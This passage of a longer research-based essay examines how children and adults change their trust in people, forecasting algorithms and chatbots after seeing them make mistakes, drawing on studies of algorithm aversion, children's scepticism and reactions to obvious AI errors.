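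If two of the 20 zorpies break the rule, a child who checks two has an 18/20 chance of finding no exception on the first tap and, if so, a 17/19 chance of finding none on the second. The chance of finding at least one exception is therefore 1 − (18/20 × 17/19), or about 19%. The table gives the chance of finding an exception in other cases.

| Zorpies that break the rule | 2 checks | 3 checks | 7 checks |
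|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 19% | 28% | 59% |
| 4 of 20 | 37% | 51% | 85% |
| 6 of 20 | 52% | 68% | 96% |
| 8 of 20 | 65% | 81% | 99% |

Even one extra check helps a good deal, but the simulation assumes that a child who found a two-eyed zorpie would realise the claim was false.

An ideal learner might increase their checking far more than the typical child did. Suppose statements about animals and aliens are equally reliable, and that if the claim about zorpies is false, two of the 20 zorpies don't have three eyes. By the formula for learning from a record, a child who has heard 12 true statements should give the next one a 13/14 chance of being true. After checking two zorpies and finding three eyes on each, the child should be 94% sure of the claim. A child who has heard eight true statements and four false ones should start at 9/14, and would need to find three eyes on each of 13 zorpies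 to be equally sure.

### Visible errors and easy checks

Checking was a likely response in this game partly because the children could recognise the falsehoods. They judged 94% of the animal statements correctly when all were true and 84% when some were false. Orticio and colleagues expect that misinformation children can't detect would probably not make them more sceptical.

Second, checking was easy and conclusive. One tap showed how many eyes a zorpie had, and the button for checking another was always on the screen. When checking takes more initiative, young children often don't do it. In the experiments by Vanderbilt, Heyman and Liu, preschoolers accepted an inaccurate informant's answer even though they could have asked someone else. Orticio and colleagues also cite research in which preschoolers rarely looked for more evidence when what they had been told conflicted with what they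 had seen.

A child also has to believe that checking will be informative. Some children who had heard mostly false animal facts checked only a few zorpies, and the researchers suggest that these children may have doubted whether the game would show them the truth.

It isn't clear whether the children had become suspicious of the e-book, the tablet or the experimenter, all of which stayed the same when the subject changed from animals to aliens. The aliens also came straight after the animals, and Judith Danovitch, a psychologist who wasn't involved in the research, told Scientific American (*Four-Year-Olds Respond to Misinformation by Exercising Instinctive Skepticism Muscles*) that it remains to be seen whether the effects last or extend to other domains. The studies also don't show how children would treat a doubtful claim that they couldn't check. They might reject it, as adults sometimes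 do with true headlines after seeing many false ones.

### Do children notice a chatbot's errors?

Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports a survey of 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17, of whom 67% had used chatbots and 75% had used or seen AI summaries in search results. In the survey, 42% said AI can tell true things from false ones, and 35% said it can't. The report counts only the second answer as correct. That is too simple, because current chatbots often can tell the difference, but a child who thinks a chatbot always can has little reason to check its answers.

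Children are good at spotting AI errors they can see. In *AI just keeps guessing*, Dangol, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 21 children aged 6 to 11 solve coloured-grid puzzles and compare their solutions with those of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Even children who couldn't yet read fluently quickly noticed when the model's grid was wrong.

Errors in text are harder to spot, especially when the child doesn't know the subject. Dangol and colleagues describe earlier research in which children who knew a lot about Pokémon or Star Wars caught ChatGPT's mistakes about them. Other children trusted its explanation of a multiplication problem because the steps looked logical, although the answer was wrong.

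Children can also miss ridiculous errors. Dangol and colleagues recount a report from a middle school where pupils used an AI-assisted search to research prophets for an assignment. The search returned the claim that Moses got chocolate stains out of T-shirts, and the pupils wrote it down. They would surely have laughed at it in a game that asked them to judge each statement, but a child filling in a worksheet may copy an answer without considering whether it makes sense.

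Younger children probably miss more errors than older ones. In *Age Related Differences in Children's Recognition of Errors made by AI Chatbots*, Bakhtiari and Girouard showed children aged 7 to 14 pairs of statements from chatbots, doctors or other adults and asked which one contained a mistake. Younger children found the mistake less often. The researchers had tested only 149 of a planned 288 children and describe the mistakes as grammatical, so the result may reflect reading skill more than the ability to recognise false information.

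Surveys can't show how many errors children miss. According to Common Sense Media's *Research Reveals Teens' Distrust In Tech Companies and AI-Generated Content*, 39% of teenagers who had used generative AI for schoolwork had found inaccuracies in its output. The other 61% may have received only correct answers or overlooked some wrong ones. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) concludes that students catch obvious errors in familiar subjects but miss subtle ones in complex or unfamiliar ones, where they most need help.

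### What teenagers do after a wrong answer

Teenagers who do notice errors often keep using the chatbot. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 Chinese students aged 16 to 19 for *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots*. Fourteen had received unsatisfactory answers, including made-up references for an essay, but most of them rarely considered giving up the tool. Many blamed the way they had asked and tried rewording the question. After several bad answers, they were more likely to cut back on that kind of question than to distrust the chatbot in general.

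A chatbot's accuracy varies by subject, so it is sensible for students to ask fewer questions of the kind it got wrong. Rewording a question is a less reliable test, because the second answer comes from the same source as the first. If the student doesn't know the subject, the new answer may only sound better. The researchers chose students with extensive experience of using chatbots, so the interviews leave out anyone who had stopped using them after an error.

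Children who blame their own instructions for a chatbot's errors are sometimes right. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) ran workshops in which 115 learners, from early primary school to age 18, built their own chatbots. The learners did not know that the software made a chatbot give fluent but wrong answers if its instructions were vague or incoherent, and stopped doing so once the instructions improved. But an ordinary chatbot may lack the information to answer correctly, no matter how carefully the user asks.

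The learners could also set how confident their chatbot sounded, on a scale from 1 to 3. At the medium setting, it suggested that users verify its answers, and at the high setting it stated them without that reminder. Children in primary and middle school chose average settings of 2.68 and 2.62, compared with 2.29 for high-school students, so the younger children tended to remove the reminder. But the age groups attended different programmes, and only 15 of the learners were in high school, so the difference may not be due to age.

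Some of the middle-school students deliberately built chatbots that gave wrong answers. One of these students called both of their chatbots "pretty trustworthy", including the one designed to be wrong, because both chatbots did what they were meant to do. So a child who tells a researcher that a chatbot is trustworthy may not mean that its answers are true.

Common Sense Media's *Schoolwork and Skills That Matter* (2026) asked American teenagers how they use AI for schoolwork. Of the 665 who use it, 35% said they take an answer and fix or improve it using what they know, 25% said they use an answer as it is, and 43% said they have AI check work they have already finished. They could choose more than one response.

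When a student uses a chatbot to check their own work, its errors can lead them to replace right answers with wrong ones. One student Qiu and colleagues interviewed said that if they were unsure and chose option B, but the chatbot said D, they would "definitely believe it". That is reasonable if the student has some evidence that the chatbot is more accurate than they are on such questions.

Some children gather that evidence themselves. *Ask Me Anything* (2025) describes students giving a chatbot a "trust test" by asking it questions whose answers they already knew. One seventh grader asked three questions about dinosaurs, and when the chatbot answered correctly, she considered it a credible source. This is a good way to start, because she could recognise any mistakes. If she had no idea beforehand how accurate the chatbot was, three right answers would raise its expected accuracy to 80%.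 But that figure applies to well-known facts about dinosaurs, and the chatbot might do much worse on harder questions.

### Trust in search engines and voice assistants

Children used search engines and voice assistants to answer their questions before chatbots became common. In *Children's trust in Google's ability to answer questions*, Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch (2025) asked 164 children aged seven to ten whether Google or a person would better answer questions about the past, present and future. *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots*, by Murugavel and Girouard, cites this research and three other papers by Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch as evidence that children often prefer technological sources to people.

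That preference depends on the question. Murugavel and Girouard asked 125 children aged 7 to 14 whom they would rather ask about their health. Children chose a doctor over a chatbot 98% of the time, and an ordinary adult over a chatbot 60% of the time. Some explained their choice by what people or technology can and can't do, so they weren't just picking the source they liked best overall.

In an interview for the podcast Parenting Understood (2025), Lauren Girouard-Hallam described children's trust in technology as low at first, highest at around seven to ten, and lower again as they grow more discerning. This seems to conflict with the word game by Flanagan and colleagues, in which six- and seven-year-olds lost trust in an inaccurate partner faster than adults did. But the game showed on screen whether each answer was right, and a search engine doesn't show which of its results are wrong.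 A child who quickly loses trust after seeing errors could therefore still trust a search engine highly, because they have noticed few of its mistakes.

Older children may also trust search engines they don't know. A study of four- to eight-year-olds, presented at a meeting of the Society for Research in Child Development, found that the younger children were more cautious about unfamiliar search engines than familiar ones, while the older children trusted both equally.

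### The prediction for checking

People who notice a source's mistake will probably check its next answers more often, if they are still in the same setting and checking is easy. They may do so even on subjects they know nothing about, since the children's doubts spread from animals to aliens. A user who notices that a chatbot has named Sydney as Australia's capital is probably more likely to check what it says next about a tax form, at least in the same conversation. If checking the tax answer would take an hour, the user may accept it or give up on it.

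People will probably check a source least when it has always seemed right. That is efficient if the source is accurate, but people can't distinguish an accurate source from one whose mistakes they don't notice. A chatbot that makes only subtle errors could therefore mislead a user for longer than one that occasionally says something absurd.

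## Adults who see a forecasting algorithm make mistakes

A simple formula often predicts better than an expert. A university that combines applicants' grades and test scores by a fixed rule will usually forecast their success better than an admissions officer who reads the files. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, cite a meta-analysis of 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour, in which algorithms beat human forecasters by 10% on average. (In this research, an algorithm is any formula or rule that turns evidence into a forecast, so most of the examples are far simpler than a chatbot.)

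People often prefer a human forecast even when an algorithm's is more accurate. Most explanations of this preference rested on anecdote before Dietvorst and colleagues studied it. They suspected that people give up on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, which any forecaster of uncertain events will do.

### Betting on a model or on oneself

In the first of five studies, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They saw information about real past applicants, such as test scores and essay quality, and forecast each one's later success as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information. In the first stage, one group made 15 forecasts and learned the true result after each. A second group saw only the model's forecasts and the true results, a third made their own forecasts and saw both the model's and the true results, and a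 fourth skipped this stage.

All participants then made ten more forecasts. Before starting, they chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would count for all ten. They earned a dollar for each chosen forecast that came within five percentiles of the truth.

The model forecast more accurately than the participants in every study. Its forecasts of students' success correlated with the outcomes at 0.53, compared with 0.16 for the participants' forecasts, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Two of the studies used a different task, ranking American states by their number of airline passengers. On that task the correlations were 0.92 for the model and 0.69 for people, and people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both the model's record and the human one, and 83% of them saw the model do better.

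Yet in all four studies that made this comparison, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't. Those who had seen both the model's record and the human forecaster's were among the least likely to choose it. When the researchers counted only people who had seen the model outperform the human, the difference was still reliable in three of the four studies. The effect also appeared when people chose between the model and another participant's forecasts instead of their own, although more people chose the model in that study than in the first.

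Seeing a human make forecasting errors didn't reliably make people less willing to rely on the human's forecasts. The table shows participants' confidence ratings in the first study, from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot).

| What participants had seen | Confidence in the model | Confidence in themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Neither record | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Their own record | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| The model's record | 2.49 | 2.60 |
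| Both records | 2.63 | 2.66 |

Seeing the model perform lowered confidence in it in all four studies, while seeing the human perform lowered confidence in the human in only one. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. They call choosing a worse human forecaster over a better algorithm "algorithm aversion."

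### Expecting a perfect machine

People may lose trust in a machine because they expected too much of it. In the larger airline study, the researchers asked the 1,036 participants how many of the 50 states the model would rank exactly right, and how many they would rank exactly right themselves.

| What participants had seen | Expected from the model | Expected from themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Neither record | 30.4 | 16.7 |
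| Their own record | 25.2 | 8.4 |
| The model's record | 15.2 | 9.1 |
| Both records | 15.8 | 8.6 |
| Actual number | 6.0 | 2.2 |

Someone who expects 30 exact answers from a model that gives six should lose confidence after seeing its forecasts. Participants saw ten forecasts, of which about one would be exact. If their initial expectation of 61% carried as much weight as six observed forecasts, the formula for learning from a record would lower it to about 30%, which is what participants expected afterward. By this measure they did not overreact, and they still expected more than twice as many exact answers as the model gave.

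Participants also lowered their expectations of the model and of their own forecasts, both by about half. Even people who had seen only the model's errors expected less of themselves, presumably because they had learned that the task was hard. These answers give little support to the idea that people judge an error more harshly when a machine makes it. The confidence ratings support it better, but people may hold a machine to a higher standard than themselves when they rate their confidence.

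Dietvorst and colleagues found evidence against an older explanation, that people know algorithms do better on average but choose a human because only a human might get the answer exactly right. In every group, people expected more exact answers from the model than from themselves. Among participants in the larger airline study who individually expected this, 63% of those who hadn't seen the model perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had.

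Later experiments by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti partly revive the explanation. According to Chicago Booth, Dietvorst's business school, they found that the first unit of error bothers people more than the fifth, and the fifth more than the fifteenth. If annoyance grew with the square root of the error, for example, a forecaster who is always off by 10 would cause an average annoyance of √10, or about 3.2. One who is exactly right half the time and off by 30 otherwise would cause an average annoyance of half of √30, or about 2.7. The second forecaster would seem better, although their average error is 15 rather than 10.

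In these experiments, people chose their own forecasts more often as the task became less predictable, even though the algorithm always used the best possible strategy. This was partly because they thought their own forecasts were more likely to be perfect. Participants in the airline study had not believed this. The desire for a perfect forecast may therefore matter mainly when an outcome seems so uncertain that a formula is unlikely to predict it exactly.

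### How costly was the choice?

Participants who bet on themselves made a mistake, but it was a small one in the student task. The model's forecasts were off by about 23 percentiles on average, and the participants' by about 27. If the students were spread evenly across the percentiles, someone who answered "50" every time would have been off by an average of 25. Participants would have earned an average of $1.78 out of a possible $10 by betting on the model, and $1.38 by betting on themselves.

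It was also hard to tell from 15 forecasts that the model was better. At those rates of success, the model would average about 2.7 forecasts within five percentiles of the truth, and the participant 2.1. Of the 90 people in the first study who saw both records, 29 did not see the model make smaller errors than they did.

The airline studies are harder to explain in this way, because at least 90% of those who saw both records saw that the model did better. But the aversion was also much weaker in these studies. The correlation between seeing both records and rejecting the model was about 0.15 in the larger airline study, compared with 0.38 in the first study. People may be less put off by a model's errors when its advantage is obvious, though the studies also differed in their participants and payments. Dietvorst and colleagues mention that they ran the larger airline study because similar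 earlier ones had given weaker results.

In most of these studies, the alternative to the algorithm was the participant's own judgment, which people tend to favour over advice from any source. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets from more than 17,000 people. On average, people moved their estimates only 32% of the way towards advice from a source that seemed poor, and 48% of the way when the source seemed good.

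A supplementary experiment in Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, separates distrust of algorithms from attachment to one's own opinion. Participants chose between their own forecasts and those of another source, which the researchers described as off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Forty-six percent chose the other source when it was an algorithm, but only 21% did when it was another person. Many people who reject an algorithm in favour of their own judgment would therefore also reject an equally accurate person.

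### When people prefer the algorithm

In the first experiment of *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, all received the same advice, "163 pounds", and could then change their guess. The researchers told half of them that the figure came from an algorithm and the other half that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true because the algorithm averaged those guesses.

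The researchers measured the weight that people gave to the advice:

(final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

A person who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it completely scores 1. The average score was 0.45 for the algorithm's advice and 0.30 for advice from other people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would move to 152 on the algorithm's advice, but only to 149 on advice from other people. The true weight was 164 pounds, so both groups would have guessed more accurately if they had trusted the advice more.

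Logg and colleagues found the same preference when people forecast how popular songs would be and whom someone would find attractive. When they asked researchers in the field to predict the result of one of these experiments, the researchers expected algorithm aversion. The preference for algorithms was weaker when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

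These findings don't contradict the earlier ones, because Logg's participants did not see the algorithm make mistakes before they decided how far to trust it. In the 2015 studies, too, most people who had not seen how the model or the human performed chose the model. Logg and colleagues point out that other researchers often cite the 2015 studies as evidence that people generally dislike algorithms, although those studies tested the effect of seeing an algorithm make mistakes.

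People can be more willing to rely on a machine than on a person when something may go wrong. In *Till Tech Do Us Part* (Kormylo, Adjerid and colleagues, 2025), participants in an experimental financial market could delegate decisions to a human or an algorithmic adviser, with the same risk of betrayal from either. Fear of betrayal made them less willing to use the human, which reduced their earnings by 20%, but it had no such effect with the algorithm. This is consistent with Baier's account, in which a machine can disappoint people but not betray them.

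### Forecasts that people can change

In the 2015 studies, people had to accept all of the model's forecasts or none. In the first study of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, 288 people forecast students' scores on a mathematics test, knowing that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose to use it, compared with 76% when they could alter each forecast by up to ten percentiles.

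People were more likely to choose a model when they could adjust its forecasts even slightly. In a second study, with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts. About 70% chose it when they could change each forecast by up to ten, five or two percentiles, with no clear difference between the limits. Those allowed to change forecasts by up to ten percentiles changed them by five on average.

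In a third study, participants used the model for ten forecasts and then learned how far off those forecasts were. Over 80% in every group chose to use it again in some form, and most wanted to combine its forecasts with their own judgment. Those who chose to adjust the model's forecasts by up to ten percentiles had an average error of 17.9 in the second round, about the same as those who used the model alone. The average error was 20.3 for people who adjusted freely and 24.5 for people who used only their own forecasts. People chose their own methods, so better forecasters may have favoured some of them.

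The freedom to change forecasts makes people more willing to use another person's forecasts as well as an algorithm's. In the supplementary experiment, it raised the share of people who chose the algorithm from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%. People seem to dislike giving up all control, whether to a machine or to another person.

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the test with a new task, forecasting hourly bicycle rentals. In their preregistered experiment, the 280 participants were again more willing to use a model when they could adjust its forecasts. The researchers also showed some participants graphs of how the weather and the time of day affected the model's forecasts, but this made no significant difference to whether they used the model.

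Some of Bohlen's participants may have spotted real errors in the model's forecasts. Sixty-eight people were more accurate than the model, and 67 of them could see its forecasts. But over only 20 forecasts, a few people who made random adjustments would also have been more accurate than the model.

Less encouragingly, Kilburn and Jackson (2025) report in a conference poster, *Algorithm Aversion Persists*, that experience with a decision aid lowered people's trust in it and that being able to customise it made no significant difference. However, they measured trust, while the other experiments measured reliance.

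Chatbot users can nearly always edit an answer or use only part of it. The strongest cases of algorithm aversion come from choices where people couldn't do this, so they probably overstate how readily someone would stop using a chatbot after a mistake. A user may instead keep using the chatbot but check or rewrite more of its answers.

### Machines that seem unable to learn

Participants in the 2015 studies rated people above the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, although they thought the model was better at avoiding obvious mistakes. In seven preregistered studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022), in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, found that people avoid algorithmic advice partly because they assume that algorithms can't learn from their mistakes, and that evidence that an algorithm learns makes people more willing to use it.

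Labeling an algorithm as "learning" can make people more willing to use it. In *Preventing algorithm aversion*, Chacon, Kausel and colleagues (2025) ran five studies in which 1,167 people made financial or healthcare decisions with money at stake. Participants used algorithms with this label more than unlabeled ones.

People are right that a fixed formula like the admissions model won't learn. But that was a poor reason to reject it in the 2015 studies, because participants got no feedback during the forecasts that counted and so had little chance to improve either. The choice should have depended on whether the model or the participant was already more accurate. Labeling a system as able to learn doesn't show whether it is more accurate than the user, and could also lead people to rely more on a bad system.

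It is especially easy to misjudge whether a chatbot has learned from a correction. If it says Sydney is the capital of Australia and a user corrects it, it will probably say Canberra for the rest of the conversation. This shows that it can use a correction made earlier in the same conversation, but it may still make the same mistake in a new one, with the same user or someone else.

### What people are used to

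People may also judge algorithms harshly because humans normally do the job. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) tested this in two studies with 1,199 people. In one, a college tested its admissions process by asking either an officer or an algorithm to pick out 30 applicants who had failed to graduate. The officer or algorithm missed 16 of them. In the other, a person or an algorithm missed 12 of 30 faulty loudspeakers.

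Some participants read that humans usually did this work, and others read that algorithms did. In both versions, the usual method had been used for ten years, 85% of similar organisations relied on it, and the system depended on it. The table shows how many participants recommended the person or algorithm for future use after the errors.

| | Person who erred | Algorithm that erred |
|---|---|---|
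| Admissions, people usually do it | 55% | 11% |
| Admissions, algorithms usually do it | 18% | 19% |
| Loudspeakers, people usually do it | 48% | 6% |
| Loudspeakers, algorithms usually do it | 7% | 31% |

When algorithms were the usual method, people no longer favoured the human, and in the loudspeaker study they favoured the algorithm. They still thought the algorithm's errors were somewhat more serious, so convention doesn't explain all of the difference.

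The result also doesn't show that people were merely attached to what was familiar, because a method that most organisations have used for ten years is probably not terrible, and a reasonable person could treat that history as a record of past successes. The description combined three advantages, so the studies can't show which one mattered. Participants were judging an imaginary college or company, so they lost nothing if they recommended the worse method.

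The finding suggests that algorithm aversion may fade where people get used to algorithms. Few people would go back to a paper map because a navigation app sent them down a closed road. Someone who has used a chatbot for years to draft letters may likewise treat its errors as normal.

### What the combined studies show

Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation*, tried to explain why some studies find aversion to AI and others find appreciation. Their meta-analysis covers 163 studies, according to MIT's *How we really judge AI*. In their account, people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for an answer tailored to the individual. Otherwise, they prefer a human, by about half a standard deviation on average. This fits Logg's weight-guessing task, where the answer is a number and a computer seems well suited to estimating it.

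This also helps explain the 2015 result. If people start out thinking a model is much more capable than they are, and seeing its errors corrects that impression, some will switch their preference from the model to the human even if they have no special dislike of machines.

Preferences also depend on what a study asks people to do. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises another meta-analysis, which separates bystanders, who only evaluate advice, from people who have to decide whether to follow it. The meta-analysis reports a strong "human superiority effect". Pooling the two kinds of study would hide any difference between them.

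Even a clear preference for human or algorithmic advice may not affect how people use it. In two studies of geopolitical forecasting, *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice does not predict if and how it is used* found that people preferred human advice about politics and algorithmic advice about economics. These preferences didn't affect how much people changed their forecasts in response to the advice. That depended mainly on how close the advice was to what they already believed and how confident the adviser was. So people who say in a survey that they prefer human advice may still follow a chatbot's.

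People are less likely to choose a model after seeing it make errors, at least when they can't adjust its forecasts, but the evidence overall does not support a general aversion to algorithms. The size of the effect depends on what people expected of the model and on what the alternative is.

### Why four-year-olds seem to do better

Four-year-olds favoured a speaker who had been right three times out of four over one who had always been wrong. Adults who had seen a model outperform a human should likewise have favoured the model, but many chose the human. Differences between the two experiments make the adults' judgement look worse than it was.

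The children had no reason to prefer either woman before the film, so any preference for the more accurate one counted as success. Most adults preferred the model before they saw it perform, and researchers measured aversion as a drop from that level, so a group could show aversion even if most of its members still chose the model after seeing its errors. In the larger airline study, people expected the model to give almost 14 more exact answers than they would, but only about seven more once they had seen both records. An ideal learner would choose the model in either case, but four-year-olds also chose the more accurate woman less reliably when her lead was smaller.

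The children could also see the difference in accuracy more easily. A speaker either named a brush correctly or didn't, whereas a forecast can be wrong by a little or a lot. In the student task, about 18% of the model's forecasts were accurate enough to earn a dollar, compared with about 14% of participants' forecasts. Four-year-olds only slightly favoured the better speaker when the gap was 50 percentage points, so they might well have shown no preference with a gap of four.

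The children and adults also faced different choices. The children chose between two other people, one object at a time, and had no answer of their own to defend. Most of the adults chose between a model and themselves, and in the student task that one choice covered all ten forecasts. One study removed attachment to one's own judgment by making the alternative another participant, and some aversion remained. But that study used the student task, where the model's lead was hard to see, and still required a single choice for all ten forecasts.

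A fairer comparison would ask adults to choose, on each new question, whether to believe a program that is right three times out of four or a person who is always wrong. If they chose the program less often than they would choose a person with the same record, that would be good evidence that they judge a machine's errors more harshly than a person's.

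## Obvious mistakes by AI systems that are otherwise accurate

A three-year-old can recognise that calling a ball a shoe is a mistake, but not that a forecast is a few percentiles off. A person who can't name a ball probably can't name a toilet flapper either, since people who fail at something that easy usually fail at harder things too.

People can be wrong to infer from a language model's obvious mistake that it is unreliable on other tasks. A model that miscounts the letters in a common word may still summarise a long contract accurately.

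### How uneven current models are

A question that spread online in 2026 was whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. The answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich made each model choose between walking and driving and give a reason. Only 11 of the 53 chose driving the first time, according to the forum post *"Car Wash" test with 53 models* by felix089. When each model answered ten more times, five were consistently right. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, and the newer GPT-5.2 was never right. In May 2026, most of the models that chorrocks tested for *The Carwash Test, Part II* still failed.

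Stronger models have come out since, and developers can easily fix a model's answer to any one famous question. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) concedes this about its own example, a chess endgame that Claude Code mishandled despite having access to feedback and tools. But it argues that models lack some of the mental processes behind human performance, so people badly misjudge how an AI's ability carries over from one task to another. In the summer of 2026, leading language models still lost some chess games by making illegal moves, which anyone who has learned the rules can avoid.

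AI performance is also uneven across whole fields. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that AI has passed the paper's expert baselines on graduate-level science questions and difficult medical diagnoses, but people still do better than robots at household chores. Some of the paper's other comparisons use scores from 2023 to 2025, which newer systems have surpassed.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) sorted quiz questions by how often people and AI systems answered them correctly. Some were much harder for people and others much harder for AI, but 18% were hard for both. A user who assumes that AI struggles with the same things as people will therefore sometimes be right.

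### Obvious mistakes and hidden ones

A mistake is obvious if a person with little expertise confidently recognises it as one. *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes* (Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, presented in 2026) reports four experiments on such mistakes. In the first, participants avoided an algorithm that made obvious mistakes, but those whose expertise the researchers had increased avoided it less.

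Two of the other experiments compared obvious mistakes with mistakes that were just as wrong but harder to spot. One used a predictive model that estimated quantities, and the other used a language model that answered reasoning questions. In both, obvious mistakes put people off more. People avoided a person who made an obvious mistake much as they avoided an algorithm that made the same one. The remaining experiment directly replicated an influential study of algorithm aversion and suggested that obvious mistakes had contributed to the aversion there too.

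These results suggest that some of what looks like a special intolerance of machines is a reaction to mistakes that would discredit a person too. The conference abstract doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the effects, so it is hard to say how much of the intolerance this explains.

The abstract also doesn't explain why expertise helped. One possible reason is that experts can check more of a system's answers. Suppose a chatbot answers 20 questions about tax, 19 correctly and one absurdly. A user who knows nothing about tax can judge only the absurd answer. The formula for learning from a record then gives an expected accuracy of 1/3, which is a reasonable estimate given what the user can check. An accountant who can confirm the other 19 answers should expect 20/22, or 91%.

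People who react mainly to obvious mistakes may also switch from a system whose errors they would have caught to one whose errors they won't notice. For example, a user who asks for this year's tax allowance will ignore a reply that contains a recipe, but may copy last year's allowance onto their tax form.

### A parenting chatbot that misunderstood the question

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested reactions to obvious mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website. Dewey picks its answers from a set that people have checked, so when it fails, it usually gives good advice about something else. A parent who asks which car seat to buy might be told where in the car to install it, or might get a comparison of baby food brands. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily misunderstand the question and give the first one.

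The researchers took pairs of real conversations in which parents had asked the same thing in different words. Other parents rated the two answers in each pair as equally useless, but thought a reasonable person would be much more likely to make one misunderstanding than the other. Then 905 current or expecting parents read three conversations in which Dewey was helpful, followed by two in which it wasn't. About half saw the more reasonable failures, and the rest saw the stranger ones.

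After the strange failures, parents' estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% further than after the reasonable ones, and their trust fell 75% further. At the end, parents chose between links to Dewey and to a collection of parenting articles. Of those who had seen reasonable failures, 49% chose Dewey, compared with 39% of those who had seen strange ones. In the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (about six) used it. Because these numbers are so small, the difference in use is much less certain than the difference in parents' choices.

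Both groups had seen three useful answers and two useless ones. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that parents could learn nothing extra about Dewey's quality from the strange failures, because the program measures the similarity of texts differently from people. That is true of Dewey, but a parent who didn't know how it worked had some reason to wonder whether a program that confuses car seats with baby food was working at all.

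### From easy questions to hard ones

Dreyfuss and Raux also describe how people use a source's performance on one question to predict its performance on another. In their model, a person assumes that a source has a single level of ability, that more able sources do better on every question, and that every source does worse as questions get harder. School examiners make much the same assumptions when they score tests. According to the model, people go wrong when they judge what is hard for an AI by what is hard for a human, which Dreyfuss and Raux call "human projection".

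Suppose a user thinks a source is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong source correctly answers 99% of easy questions and 90% of hard ones, and a weak one correctly answers 80% and 40%. Before seeing any answers, the user should expect the source to be right on a hard question 65% of the time. The table shows how one answer should change that estimate.

| What the user sees | Expected accuracy on the next hard question |
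|---|---|
| Right answer to an easy question | 68% |
| Right answer to a hard question | 75% |
| Wrong answer to an easy question | 42% |
| Wrong answer to a hard question | 47% |

Getting an easy question wrong damages trust in a source the most, because reliable sources rarely get easy questions wrong. This reasoning is sound if the source is less accurate on harder questions.

To see whether people reason this way about AI, Dreyfuss and Raux used 414 multiple-choice questions from international school mathematics tests. They measured difficulty by how many adults got each question wrong. An August 2023 version of ChatGPT answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for people, and did about equally well on questions that people found easy and hard. Current models are much better at school mathematics, but the experiment tests people's expectations, so it only matters that ChatGPT's accuracy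 didn't depend on how hard people found the questions.

The 911 people who predicted ChatGPT's results overestimated it on easy questions and underestimated it on hard ones, expecting it to get about 90% of the easiest right and 65% of the hardest. Another 222 people, who predicted how a random person would do, expected a steeper fall, from 85% to 30%.

The researchers then showed people one answer to an easy or a hard question and asked them to predict the result on another hard question. As the model implies, failing an easy question lowered expectations more than failing a hard one. The extra drop was an estimated five percentage points for ChatGPT and 11 for a person. So participants treated failures on easy questions as informative about an AI, but apparently less so than about a person.

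Earlier experiments found a similar effect on behavior when participants searched for targets with an automated aid that sometimes made mistakes. If the aid made some of its mistakes on easy searches, participants trusted it less and disagreed with it more on difficult searches, where they most needed help.

People also assume that an AI's ability at one task predicts its ability at others. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that participants kept this belief even when they saw evidence against it.

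People don't always judge a language model's ability on one question by its answer to another. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 judgments on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from arithmetic to law. Each participant estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different one, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise it. For instance, they would have no reason to change their estimate for an arithmetic question after seeing an answer about a television comedy.

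A wrong answer from an AI system was more likely than a right one to change people's minds about how well it would do on other questions. Vafa and colleagues trained a program to predict these changes, and it put the chance that someone would revise an estimate at 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. It also predicted that a correct answer to a basic question about colour would hardly affect how well people expected the system to do on a complex chemistry question, but that a wrong answer would.

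### What the wrong assumption costs

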